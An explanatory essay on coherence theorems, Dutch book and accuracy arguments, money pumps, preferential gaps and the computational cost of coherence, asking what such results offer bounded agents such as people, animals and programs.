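# Coherence theorems and optimality bounds as advice for bounded agents

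## What are coherence theorems, optimality bounds and bounded agents?

Coherence theorems are results in decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty. Some show that an agent whose beliefs or preferences break certain consistency rules will end up with a strategy that some alternative beats. Others show that an agent who follows the rules chooses as if it were weighing probabilities and values. Optimality bounds come from the theory of algorithms, the branch of computer science that studies step-by-step methods for solving problems. An optimality bound is a proven limit on how far a method's result can fall short of the best possible one.

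In this literature, an agent is anything that makes choices, such as a person, an animal, a firm or a computer program. A bounded agent has limited time, memory, information and computing power, as all real agents do. Coherence theorems and optimality bounds each supply a standard for judging agents, and a bounded agent may be unable to meet either one. Economists, psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have argued since at least the 1950s about how such an agent should respond to that.

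### One decision, and the terms it needs

Suppose a woman is selling her house, and a buyer offers her $16,000 today. (The prices are low because the example adapts one from 1955.) If she turns him down, she expects that either another buyer will pay $25,000 or nobody will and she will have to sell for $14,000. She puts the chance of the better outcome at 0.3. This is her credence, or degree of belief in a proposition, on a scale from 0 to 1. Her credence in the worse outcome should be 0.7, because exactly one of the two will happen and the axioms of probability require credences in such a pair to add up to 1.

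Credences that conform to the axioms are coherent. Baron (2012), in *The point of normative models in judgment and decision making*, gives the example of someone who assigns a probability of 0.6 to X winning a competition and 0.7 to Y winning it. If there can be only one winner, these credences are incoherent because they add up to more than 1, and one can see this without knowing anything about X or Y.

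A utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is for the agent. To get the expected utility of an option, multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. In symbols, an option with outcomes *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, which have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, is worth

V = *p*₁·*u*(*x*₁) + *p*₂·*u*(*x*₂) + …

If the seller cares only about dollars, waiting is worth 0.3 × $25,000 + 0.7 × $14,000 = $17,300 on average, so she should turn down the $16,000. But she may owe the bank $15,000 and face ruin if she gets less. Then she might assign a utility of 0 to $14,000, 0.9 to $16,000 and 1 to $25,000. Waiting now has an expected utility of 0.3 and selling has 0.9, so she should sell. Her credences are the same in both cases. Expected utility theory specifies how to combine credences with utilities, but not what she should value.

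Preferences, too, are coherent if they satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. Two of those axioms come up often in the dispute. Completeness requires that, for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that an agent who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, also likes A at least as much as C.

Some choices don't need this machinery. Suppose two estate agents offer the seller the same service. One charges a flat $300. The other charges $300, plus another $200 if the house sells for more than $20,000. The second contract is dominated, meaning it is never better than the first and is worse in at least one possible case. If the second agent charged $500 regardless of the sale price, that contract would be strictly dominated, meaning worse in every case, and few people would knowingly sign it.

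Coherence theorems extend that thought from single contracts to whole patterns of belief and preference. One family proves that incoherent credences or preferences are dominated, for instance because the agent would accept bets that together lose money whatever happens (a Dutch book) or trades that leave it with less than it began with (a money pump). Another family proves that probabilities and utilities can represent any coherent set of preferences. Bell, Raiffa and Tversky explain this second result in *Descriptive, Normative, and Prescriptive Interactions in Decision Making* (1988) by saying that anyone who can compare actions consistently must behave as if they had assigned probabilities and utilities and worked out the expected values. "As if" means that the agent need not have calculated anything.

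For an example of an optimality bound, suppose the seller no longer has credences. She knows only that every offer will lie between $10,000 and $40,000 and that she must answer each one before the next arrives. She decides to take the first offer of $20,000 or more, or the last offer if none gets that high. This rule guarantees her at least half of the best offer in the sequence. If an offer of $20,000 or more arrives, she gets at least half of the $40,000 maximum. If none does, she gets at least $10,000, which is more than half of the best offer because every offer was below $20,000. She cannot be sure of getting the best offer without seeing the future. In computer science, the competitive ratio is the worst-case ratio between a result like hers and that of someone who sees every offer in advance.

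She plainly cannot have perfect foresight. Full coherence is also demanding, because it requires more than credences that add up correctly. An agent with coherent credences must be certain of every logical truth, however hard it is to work out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes a 1967 example from the statistician Leonard Savage, in which a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π must compute the digit to comply fully with the theory, even if the computation costs more than the prize.

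### Simon's complaint

The economist and political scientist Herbert Simon gave the classic statement of the difficulty in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). He criticized "economic man", the imaginary decision maker of economic theory, who knows nearly everything relevant about his surroundings, has stable preferences, and can compute which option ranks highest. Simon wanted to replace this ideal with a kind of rational behaviour that fits "the computational capacities that are actually possessed by organisms".

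Simon began by spelling out what the usual rules of choice require. To maximise expected value, an organism must specify every possible outcome exactly, so that nothing unanticipated can happen. It must also attach a definite pay-off to each outcome, rank all the pay-offs in a single order, and attach a definite probability to each outcome of each action. He then claimed that there was "a complete lack of evidence" that people can do, or actually do, these computations in choices of any complexity. This is more careful than the claim people often credit him with. He did not say that he had proved the computations impossible, he allowed that the unconscious might be a better decision maker than the conscious mind, and he based his own proposals on common experience, or what he called casual empiricism.

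Simon estimated that a sequence of sixteen moves in the middle game of chess, eight by each player, allows about 10²⁴ legal variations. In two middle-game positions, he instead looked for a move that led to a clearly won position, checked the opponent's replies, and stopped when he found a move that worked against them. He had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each position, far fewer than an exhaustive search would require. Two positions are a small sample, though, and the procedure does not guarantee that a suitable move exists.

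Simon makes the same point about money with the house sale. The seller sorts prices into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, with the line at, say, $15,000, and takes the first satisfactory offer, which Simon later called satisficing. Anyone would rather have $25,000 than $16,000, even though both are satisfactory. Simon's answer to this objection was that the seller may never have both offers at once, since they may come one at a time and she has to answer each as it comes.

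In an appendix, Simon worked out the optimal acceptance price, the lowest offer the seller should take each day. It equals the price she can expect if she does not sell that day and sets all her later acceptance prices optimally. If there is a final day on which the house is certain to sell, she can start there and work backwards. But she needs almost complete information about the probabilities of offers on all the days to come. A seller without that information will start with a high price, watch what people offer, and adjust her price until she accepts something, without calculating any probabilities. Simon thought that people found this method good enough in a wide range of practical situations.

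The article contains the idea of bounded rationality but not the phrase, which Giarlotta and Petralia (2024), in *Simon's bounded rationality*, trace to its first appearance in a 1957 book by Simon. Simon observed that part of what we call an agent's environment may lie inside its skin. An animal's computing capacity limits what it can do, just as its top speed does. Some of these inner limits have been roughly estimated for humans. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* cites George Miller's 1956 estimate that short-term memory holds about seven items, and later work that puts the number as low as four.

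In 1955, Simon still kept a role for the old standard. He separated the question of how an organism should behave given its limits from the question of how its capabilities might grow so that it could act more rationally as "judged from the mountain-top of a more complete model". He added that judging which of two decision procedures is more rational usually requires constructing a broader criterion that covers both.

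### Descriptive, normative and prescriptive claims

A sentence like "rational agents maximise expected utility" is ambiguous. It can be a descriptive claim about how agents in fact choose, a normative claim about what counts as choosing best, or a prescriptive claim that a particular agent should choose that way. Baron reports that three sets of writers, including himself and Bell and colleagues, arrived at this division independently in the 1980s, but some authors use "normative" and "prescriptive" interchangeably.

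Bell and colleagues illustrate the division with an experiment by McNeil and colleagues, who asked patients, graduate students and physicians to imagine they had lung cancer and choose between two treatments. Of every 100 people who have treatment A, 90 survive the treatment and 38 are alive after five years. With treatment B, all 100 survive the treatment, but only 26 are alive after five years. When the researchers gave these figures as survival rates, 37% of the subjects preferred B, compared with 61% when they gave the same figures as death rates.

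Those percentages are descriptive facts. By most normative standards the wording should make no difference, because both versions carry the same information. But those standards do not answer the prescriptive question of what a doctor should say to a patient. McNeil and her colleagues showed some subjects both versions and pointed out the inconsistencies in their answers. Most were inclined to change one of their preferences but were not sure which. Showing both versions together produced answers much closer to those given for the death rates than to those given for the other version.

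Bell and colleagues also judge each kind of model by a different test. A descriptive model succeeds if it matches the choices people make, a normative model if it is an acceptable idealisation of rational choice, and a prescriptive model if it helps people decide better. So evidence against one kind of model need not count against another. If shoppers regularly pick dominated options, psychologists need to explain why and advisers need to help them choose better, but the principle that one should avoid dominated options may be unaffected.

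The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point with arithmetic. Peano's axioms define correct addition for both children and adults, but no sensible teacher would use them to teach a six-year-old to add, and a good course for adults will differ from a good course for children.

### Truth, standard and use

People who argue about coherence theorems and optimality bounds tend to conflate three questions: whether a theorem is true, whether its standard is the right one for judging performance, and whether trying to follow that standard helps.

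A proof establishes that a theorem's conclusion holds whenever its conditions are met. A theorem that assumes complete preferences therefore does not apply to someone who cannot rank two very different jobs. That person's indecision does not refute the theorem, nor does the theorem show that the person has done anything wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes completeness as "more mathematical convenience than principle of rationality", and mathematicians have worked out what follows without assuming it. Similarly, the house seller's guarantee applies only if offers stay between $10,000 and $40,000.

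We cannot settle by mathematics alone whether the standard is the right one. In *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on bounded rationality, Grüne-Yanoff, Marchionni and Moscati (2014) distinguish standards of internal consistency, such as transitive preferences, from standards of external performance, such as the pay-off that a rule earns in a given environment. An agent can do well by one and badly by the other. Nathan Berg, a contributor to the issue, holds that no empirical evidence closely connects the consistency of a decision procedure with the well-being it produces. Wade Hands, another contributor, replies in effect that there is also little evidence of lasting gains in well-being for people who adopt the simple rules that Berg favours.

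Optimality bounds raise the same sort of doubt. The guarantee of half the best offer concerns the worst possible sequence of offers, and a seller who knows her local market may care much more about a typical one. Some philosophers also dispute whether an ideal that nobody can reach should be a standard at all.

Even if the theorem is true and everyone accepts the standard, trying to follow it may be a bad idea. Baron, who defends expected utility as the main normative standard for decisions, points out that calculation takes time and that lost time usually lowers utility. A person who works through the full calculation can therefore do worse, by the standard of expected utility itself, than a person who uses a rough rule. But he also notes that someone who simply asks which option has the best results for everyone affected may save time, because they focus on what matters and don't have to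 weigh one principle against another.

An adviser can also use a coherence axiom such as transitivity to help someone choose, but the choice can depend on which comparisons the adviser offers. Bell and colleagues imagine a Mr Johnson who cannot choose between two very different options, A and C. His adviser invents a third option, B, such that Johnson prefers A to B and B to C. If he wants his preferences to be transitive, he now has a reason to choose A. But a clever adviser might equally have invented an option D that Johnson ranks below C and above A, and he would then have chosen C.

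How often such help leaves people better off is an empirical question, and Bell and colleagues had little evidence on it when they wrote. Although they were committed to expected utility as a decision aid, they admitted that they could cite no trial in which researchers taught the method to fifty randomly chosen decision makers and compared them with fifty others. Some laboratory results were favourable, but sceptics did not find them very convincing. Bell and colleagues thought the wisest advice for some people might be to carry on deciding as they already did.

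## What do the coherence theorems prove?

Suppose a woman has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.6 that it will not. Her credences are incoherent, since they add up to 1.2. Two well-known proofs show that she could do better. One measures her loss in money and the other in distance from the truth.

### Two tickets on the weather

Suppose an agent has credence 0.6 that it will rain and 0.6 that it won't, and her credence in an event is also the price she thinks fair for a ticket that pays $1 if it happens. A bookmaker can sell her a ticket on each outcome for 60 cents, or $1.20 for the pair. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so she loses 20 cents whatever the weather. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. If both her credences were 0.4, the bookmaker could buy the two tickets from her for 80 cents, and she would again lose 20 cents because she would have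 to pay him $1.

Frank Ramsey mentioned the idea in passing, and Bruno de Finetti developed it in the 1930s. The general result, the Dutch book theorem, is that for any set of betting prices that violates the probability axioms, there is a set of bets at those prices on which one side loses whatever happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives a recipe for each axiom:

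- Someone with a credence of −0.1 in rain will pay a bookmaker 10 cents to take a $1 ticket off her hands. She loses 10 cents if it stays dry and $1.10 if it rains.
- Someone with a credence of only 0.9 that it will either rain or not will sell, for 90 cents, a ticket that is certain to cost her $1.
- Suppose two events cannot both happen, and someone's credence that one or the other will happen is lower than the sum of her credences in each. The bookmaker sells her the two separate tickets and buys the combined ticket from her. If her credence is higher than the sum, he reverses the trades.

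John Kemeny and R. S. Lehman independently proved in 1955 that people who obey the probability axioms are not exposed to a sure loss. If they were just as exposed as everyone else, the Dutch book theorem would be a poor reason to obey the axioms. This converse Dutch book theorem has a short proof when the number of bets is finite. If an agent's credences are coherent, every bet at her own prices has an expected value of zero by those credences, and so does any bundle of such bets. A bundle that lost money in every possible case would have a negative expected value, so no such bundle exists.

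Both theorems depend on what counts as a certain loss. The weakest version of the axioms requires certainty only about the truths of propositional logic. An agent could satisfy it, bet that something is both red and green all over, and be sure to lose. An agent who satisfies the basic axioms may also be open to a Dutch book for breaking a further rule, such as the extension of the addition rule to infinitely many events. Kemeny and Lehman avoided at least some of these cases by restricting which bets count.

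Neither theorem implies that the woman will actually lose money. She may never meet a bookmaker, and if she does, she can refuse to bet. She might even profit. She thinks 60 cents is a fair price for selling a ticket as well as for buying one, so a careless bookmaker could buy both from her for $1.20 and leave her 20 cents up. Alan Hájek used this symmetry to construct a "Czech Book Argument", in which the chance of a sure gain is a reason to violate the axioms. He also showed that the argument is blocked if people accept favourable bets as well as fair ones. A coherent person can then make sure gains too, for instance by buying both tickets at 45 cents each, but is still not open to sure losses.

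Incoherence therefore exposes an agent to exploitation. This matters most when she has to bet against an opponent who is trying to win. Even then, he has to spot the inconsistency, and he may miss it if it depends on a complicated logical truth. A later section addresses the experimental question of how often real people have been exploited in this way.

### Accuracy instead of money

Joyce (1998), in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, objected that the Dutch book argument may show that incoherent credences are imprudent for someone who bets, but doesn't show what is wrong with them as beliefs. He wanted an argument based only on accuracy.

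The Brier score is one way to measure accuracy. Count a true proposition as 1 and a false one as 0, take the difference between each of these numbers and the credence, square the differences and add them up. A lower score is better. If it rains, the woman scores

(1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52.

If it stays dry, she also scores 0.52. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would have scored 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 in either case, so we can tell that they are closer to the truth than hers without knowing the weather.

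The reason is easier to see on a graph with the credence in rain on one axis and the credence in no rain on the other. The two possible truths are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent pairs of credences form the straight line between them. Her pair, (0.6, 0.6), lies off the line. The nearest point on the line is (0.5, 0.5), and by Pythagoras's theorem, moving there brings her closer to both ends. The squared distance she moves is 0.02, which equals the difference between the two scores.

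De Finetti proved the same for any finite list of propositions. For every incoherent set of credences, some coherent set has a strictly lower Brier score in every possible case. Joyce illustrates this with credences of 0.6 and 0.2 in a proposition and its negation, which do worse than 0.7 and 0.3 whether or not the proposition is true. To go beyond the Brier score, he set out conditions that he thought any reasonable measure of accuracy must satisfy, and argued that incoherent credences are dominated on every measure that satisfies them.

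Much therefore depends on the conditions. If one adds up the errors without squaring them, the woman's total error is 1 in either weather, the same as for credences of 0.5 and 0.5, so her incoherence doesn't make her less accurate. With three horses in a race, incoherent credences can even have the lower total error. Someone who gives each horse a credence of 1/3 has a total error of 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 4/3, whichever horse wins. Someone who gives each horse a credence of 0 is incoherent, because one of them must win, but has a total error of only 1. The theorem is secure, but the choice of measure is a philosophical matter, and defenders of the accuracy argument need a reason to reject this one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* describes several attempts to supply one, including two from 2010 that single out the Brier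 score.

Each incoherent set of credences does worse than some particular coherent set, but it can do better than others. *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, 2016) compares two people's beliefs about whether HIV causes AIDS. One has a credence of 0.01 that it does and 0.99 that it doesn't, which is coherent. The other has credences of 0.999 and 0.01, which are incoherent because they add up to slightly more than 1. Since HIV does cause AIDS, the coherent person has the worse Brier score, about 1.96 compared with about 0.0001. A similar error by the South African government delayed treatment and, on one estimate, led to some 330,000 deaths.

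### Better, but out of reach

A bounded agent can sometimes use the news that a better set of credences exists. In the rain example she can, because halving the excess is easy to do in her head. But suppose someone has ten seconds to give a credence that 8,051 is prime, and says 0.5. The number is 83 × 97, so it is not prime in any possible case, and a credence of 0 would have been better in all of them. She could have said 0 just as easily, but she had no way of finding out in ten seconds that it was the better answer. If she were told that her credence is dominated, she would learn only that the right answer is better than a guess.

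In other cases, the agent cannot adopt the better credences at all. A weather gadget might store only three levels of confidence, 0, 0.4 and 0.8, for rain and for no rain. None of the nine possible pairs adds up to 1, so each is incoherent and dominated by some coherent pair. The pair (0.4, 0.4) scores 0.52 in either weather. It is dominated by (0.5, 0.5), which the gadget cannot store, but not by any of the other eight pairs. De Finetti's theorem would be useful to an engineer who wanted to improve the gadget, but it gives no reason to switch the gadget, as built, from (0.4, 0.4) to another pair.

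Dominance is relative to a set of alternatives, and in these theorems that set includes every possible assignment of credences. Even checking whether a given set of bets is a Dutch book can be hard. A reader's comment under the online essay *Dutch Books and Decision Theory* sketches a proof that the problem is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every case.

### Trading in a circle

Preferences can go wrong in much the same way as credences. Suppose a man prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea, and will pay 10 cents to trade any of these drinks for one he prefers. He starts with a cup of tea.

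1. A trader offers him cocoa for his tea and 10 cents. He prefers cocoa to tea, so he accepts.
2. The trader offers him coffee for his cocoa and 10 cents. He prefers coffee to cocoa, so he accepts.
3. The trader offers him tea for his coffee and 10 cents. He prefers tea to coffee, so he accepts.

He now has the tea he began with and 30 cents less. This is a money pump, and the trader can repeat the trades for as long as the man has money and the same preferences.

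This pump works only if the man, besides having circular preferences, takes each offer without thinking about the next one. Suppose he knows that the trader will make these three offers and will leave as soon as he refuses one. He can work backwards from the last offer. If he ever holds the coffee, he will trade it for tea, so accepting the second offer would leave him with tea. He prefers the cocoa he would already have, so he should take the first offer and refuse the second. He then ends up with cocoa and has spent only 10 cents. Philosophers have devised more elaborate pumps that work on people who look ahead, but those need further assumptions about how such people plan.

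### Turning preferences into numbers

The most famous result in this area contains no bookmaker and no trader. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved it in the 1940s. It concerns preferences over lotteries, meaning options that yield various outcomes with known probabilities, and it has four axioms. Two of them are completeness and transitivity, which the seller's decision about her house has already introduced. The others concern mixtures:

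- Independence: if someone prefers X to Y, she also prefers a lottery with some chance of X and otherwise Z to a lottery with the same chance of Y and otherwise Z. If she prefers tea to coffee, for example, she prefers "tea on heads, water on tails" to "coffee on heads, water on tails".
- Continuity: if she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then she prefers Y to some mixture of X and Z in which Z is likely enough, and prefers to Y some other mixture in which Z is unlikely enough.

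An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if one can assign utilities to outcomes so that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. To find these utilities, one assigns 0 to the worst outcome and 1 to the best. An outcome in between has utility p if she finds it exactly as good as a lottery with chance p of the best outcome and chance 1 − p of the worst. The indebted house seller gave $16,000 a utility of 0.9, so she would be indifferent between $16,000 for certain and a lottery with a 0.9 chance of $25,000 and a 0.1 chance of $14,000.

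Leonard Savage's theorem of 1954 does not require known probabilities. He started with preferences between acts whose results depend on unknown facts, and derived both utilities and credences from them. If someone would rather have $10 if it rains than $10 if it doesn't, she evidently considers rain more likely than not. This inference works only if $10 is worth the same to her in both kinds of weather. It would fail for an umbrella, which is worth more to her in the rain, so Savage needed an axiom to exclude such cases. He also assumed completeness, transitivity and the sure-thing principle, a version of independence under which the choice between two acts should not depend on cases where both have the same result. Finally, he assumed that the possibilities can be divided ever more finely, so that there are always events less likely than any given one.

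These are representation theorems. They establish what form an agent's preferences can take if the axioms hold, but not what she would lose by violating one. Someone who would accept no risk of death, however small, for an extra dollar violates continuity. One may find that attitude odd, since she presumably accepts small risks of death when she crosses roads. But von Neumann and Morgenstern's proof contains no sequence of trades that leaves her worse off, so the claim that violating continuity will harm her needs a separate argument.

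### Wald's theorem

The statistician Abraham Wald came closest to joining the two kinds of result. His complete class theorem concerns policies, which specify what to do for each thing one might observe. Suppose a man hears a weather forecast that is right 80% of the time, whether the day turns out wet or dry. Carrying an umbrella costs him 1 unit of nuisance, and getting soaked costs him 10. He has four policies to choose from, with these average losses:

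| Policy | If it rains | If it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Always carry the umbrella | 1 | 1 |
| Carry it when the forecast is rain | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| Never carry it | 10 | 0 |
| Carry it only when the forecast is dry | 8.2 | 0.8 |

The last policy is dominated, because following the forecast does better in both kinds of weather. None of the other three is dominated, and each minimises expected loss for some credence in rain. Always carrying the umbrella is best if the credence is above about 0.31, following the forecast is best between about 0.03 and 0.31, and never carrying it is best below about 0.03.

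More generally, if there are finitely many states, actions and observations, and policies can be randomised, a policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some credences that give every state a probability above zero. But the theorem takes the losses of 1 and 10 as given, so it assumes that the man can already compare every outcome with every other. It also assumes that he can adopt any policy.

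Wald's theorem also offers little practical advice. A man who lives in the rainiest city in the world and never carries an umbrella has an undominated policy. If anything is wrong with his policy, it is that it suits only someone with a tiny credence in rain, and the theorem gives him no reason to think his own credence should be higher.

### Can preferences have gaps?

Some writers on AI safety draw from these results the stronger conclusion that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. They expect sufficiently advanced AI systems to avoid such strategies, and so infer that these systems will be expected utility maximisers. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, checked the theorems they cite and found none that proves the claim about dominated strategies. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and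 of Savage do not involve dominated strategies. The Dutch book theorem does, but it constrains credences, not preferences. Wald's theorem applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

Completeness is the axiom Thornley mainly disputes. Thornley argues that an agent can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent between them, even if she will choose one when she has to. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and it makes her preferences incomplete. A small improvement to one option can distinguish a gap from indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer either pot once a dollar is added to it. But someone who can't say whether she prefers a Fabergé egg or her long-lost wedding album may still have no preference when a dollar is added to the egg, in which case she has a preferential gap between them.

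A trader might be able to exploit the gap. Suppose she has the egg. He offers her the album for it, and since she doesn't prefer the egg, she may accept. He then offers to return the egg for the album plus a dollar, and since she doesn't prefer to keep the album and the dollar, she may accept that too. She has then lost a dollar for nothing. But she could have refused either offer without acting against any preference, unlike the tea drinker, whose preferences favoured every trade.

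Thornley therefore proposes that she never choose anything that is worse, by her own preferences, than something she has already turned down. Once she has given up the egg, she will not accept the egg minus a dollar. He argues that this policy protects her from every money pump that targets incomplete preferences and never requires her to act against a preference. The proof assumes that her strict preferences are transitive, that she knows which trades are coming, and that she can work backwards from the last one.

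Suppose there are two steps, and she turns down A in order to choose later between B and C. Since she can look ahead, she would do this only if at least one of B and C was no worse than A. If B is worse than A, the policy forbids B and she must take C. She can't prefer B to C, because then C would also be worse than A by transitivity, and she would not have turned down A.

In the discussion below the essay, one commenter objected to the title on the grounds that all theorems have conditions, and people who describe a theorem in plain English usually leave some of them out. The commenter also supplied a small theorem to show that coherence theorems exist. If an agent has a fixed price for every switch between two situations, and never makes a net payment over a series of switches that ends where it began, then its preferences between situations cannot be circular. Thornley accepted the theorem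 but pointed out that it rules out only circular preferences. Expected utility requires much more, including completeness, which the commenter had assumed by giving the agent a price for every switch. By the end they agreed on the mathematics and disagreed mainly about whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake. The title does seem a little strong, since Wald's theorem needs only the words "with complete and transitive preferences" to become the kind of result people had in mind, although that condition excludes exactly the agents in dispute.

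A reply that matters more for bounded agents is that the woman has to anticipate future offers as well as remember past ones. Suppose she has the egg, and the trader would offer her the egg plus a dollar once she had traded it for the album. If she keeps the egg because she doesn't prefer the album, she misses out on the dollar. Real agents rarely know what offers are coming. Thornley thinks that when such an agent ends up worse off, we can blame her ignorance or poor reasoning rather than her preferences. She could also put probabilities on future offers and treat each trade as a lottery over where it might lead. That may be a good defence of gaps, but it relies on memory, foresight and calculation, which a bounded agent is short of.

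Critics have also suggested that the policy will gradually make her behave like someone with complete preferences, because each time she turns something down, she rules out some later choices. How far this goes depends on how many choices she faces, and with a wide enough range of goods the process might take longer than her lifetime.

In a 2022 book, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson gives a money-pump argument for each of the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, but Thornley notes that Gustafsson assumes completeness when arguing for the other three, so those arguments are also undermined if gaps are permissible. The tea drinker's circular preferences can still be exploited, since they contain no gaps. But the transitivity axiom also covers options that an agent likes equally well, so ruling out circles like the tea drinker's does not establish the whole axiom.

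Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013), in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, think such gaps are everywhere in ordinary life. They complain that orthodox decision theory has no advice for people who have them, and they want to revise the theory to provide it. Statisticians already have some of the tools. *Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, a paper on the mathematics of such agents, belongs to a tradition that uses many sets of probabilities and utilities instead of one. The agent prefers one option to another only when every set ranks it higher, and has a gap when the sets rank the two differently.

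### What counts as the same option?

All of these arguments assume that one can tell when an agent faces the same option twice. In 1993 the economist Amartya Sen raised a difficulty with this assumption, using the example of a dinner guest who politely leaves the last apple in a fruit basket but would have taken one if there had been two. His choices violate a consistency rule called property alpha. Under this rule, someone who chooses an option from a large set should also choose it from any smaller set that contains it. Arkes and colleagues include the rule in a table of norms whose violations researchers have interpreted as errors, though the guest is merely being polite.

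Animals may have reasons to break transitivity itself. The biologists Alasdair Houston, John McNamara and Mark Steer showed in 2007 that an animal whose choices maximise its fitness can violate the axiom, provided the food sources it is choosing between will still be there later. A simplified case with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A forager needs one meal in the next two days, after which it can hide in safety. It knows of three places to eat:

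- A always has a large meal, but a predator kills the forager on 10% of visits.
- B always has a small meal, which is enough today but not after a day without food. The predator kills the forager on 20% of visits.
- C has no predators and large meals, but on half of all visits there is nothing to eat.

If only A and B are available, the forager should go to A, because its chance of survival is 0.9 there and 0.8 at B. If only B and C are available, it should go to B. Trying C first gives it a 0.5 chance of eating today, but if that fails, B is no help tomorrow and the forager has to try C again, so its overall chance is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. If only A and C are available, it should try C first, because it can fall back on A. This gives it a chance of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95, compared with 0.9 for going straight to A. The forager chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, and each choice gives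 it the best available chance of survival.

A defender of coherence will reply that the options have been described wrongly. Taking the last apple is a different act from taking an apple when another remains, so the guest can consistently rank taking nothing above the first and below the second. Likewise, "C with A to fall back on" and "C with B to fall back on" are different plans, with survival chances of 0.95 and 0.75. Ranking the forager's plans by those chances removes the circle.

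The reply is convincing in these two cases because there is independent evidence that the descriptions matter. Most people know the rule about the last apple, and a biologist can measure how often foragers survive. But the same reply could be made for the tea drinker. If tea instead of coffee and tea instead of cocoa are different options, his preferences are no longer circular. If every change in the alternatives creates a new option, no set of choices between pairs can violate transitivity, so the axiom is useless as advice. Completeness also becomes harder to satisfy, because the dinner guest now has to rank taking the last apple against taking an apple when another remains, and no basket could offer him both.

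We can limit this problem by treating one option as two only when the difference gives the agent a reason to care. The guest's manners provide such a reason, and so do the forager's chances of survival. Perhaps the tea drinker has a reason too, but he would have to state it. Without one, redescribing the drinks makes his preferences formally coherent, but the trader still takes 30 cents from him in each cycle of trades.

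## Can a bounded agent be coherent?

The woman who gave rain and no rain a credence of 0.6 each can correct her mistake in her head. Most incoherence is much harder to find. The probability axioms require certainty in every logical truth, including those nobody has proved yet. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If A implies B, the probability axioms require B to be at least as probable as A. If the claim about the digit is true, it follows from the rules of arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. A coherent agent must then be at least as sure of the claim as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. If the claim is false, her credence in it must be 0. Someone who has not worked out the digit and gives the claim a credence of 0.1 seems sensible, but she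 is incoherent whether the claim is true or false.

Coherence requires an agent to be certain of every theorem, which is awkward for anyone who does mathematics. In 2014 Yitang Zhang published a proof that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within a fixed distance of each other. The twin prime conjecture, which puts that distance at 2, was still unproved, but Garrabrant and colleagues were tempted to raise their credence in it. A coherent agent would already have been certain of Zhang's theorem, so being told it was true would not have changed her credence in the conjecture.

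### How much checking coherence takes

A weaker standard would require certainty only about the truths of propositional logic, which depend on how words like "and", "or" and "not" combine. Anyone can check these mechanically with a truth table, which lists every combination of true and false. In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), the philosopher Christopher Cherniak considered using a truth table to check the consistency of a person's beliefs involving only 138 logically independent propositions. Each extra proposition doubles the length of the table, so it would have 2¹³⁸ lines, or about 3.5 × 10⁴¹. A computer that checked a billion billion lines a second would need about 11 million billion years, roughly 800,000 times the age of the universe.

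Many sets of beliefs, though, are easy to check without a truth table. Suppose someone believes the first proposition, and that the first implies the second, the second implies the third, and so on up to the 138th. She can confirm in 137 short steps that all these beliefs can be true together. Checking consistency is NP-hard, but that result is about the worst cases and leaves open how often an agent will meet them.

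Credences between 0 and 1 don't make the problem easier. Computer scientists often store them in a Bayesian network, a diagram that links each variable to the variables that directly affect it. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of those other variables' values. A doctor's network might link diseases to symptoms. The credences a network defines are coherent by design, but Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that calculating them exactly is NP-hard.

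Restating Cherniak's problem as a question about chances shows why. Suppose 138 coin tosses decide which propositions are true, and a light comes on if this makes all the person's beliefs true. The chance of the light coming on is 0 if her beliefs are inconsistent and at least 1 in 2¹³⁸ otherwise. A method that always calculated such chances exactly would therefore settle every question of consistency.

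Even a rough answer can be hard to compute. Always answering 0.5 guarantees an error of at most 0.5, and Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that no fast method can guarantee a smaller error in every network when the question is how probable something is given certain evidence. Their proof assumes that NP-hard problems have no fast solution, as most computer scientists believe. It again encodes a logical puzzle as a network, so that the probability in question is 0 if the puzzle has no solution and almost 1 if it has one. Any estimate that was off by less than a half would then show whether the puzzle has a solution.

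Simulation is a common way to get rough answers, but it becomes slow when the evidence is rare. To estimate how likely a disease is given a set of symptoms, a doctor could have a computer generate imaginary patients, keep those with the right symptoms, and count how many of them have the disease. This works well for common symptoms. But if only one patient in a billion has that combination, the computer must generate billions of patients to find a handful who do.

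Some cognitive scientists have proposed that the mind gets around the problem by approximating Bayesian calculations. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij, in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, reply that approximation alone does not make these calculations feasible. Their example is finding the most probable explanation, which is the combination of true and false hypotheses that is most likely given the observations. Finding this combination is NP-hard, and so is finding one whose probability is close to the highest, or one whose probability exceeds a fixed threshold, whatever threshold between 0 and 1 is chosen.

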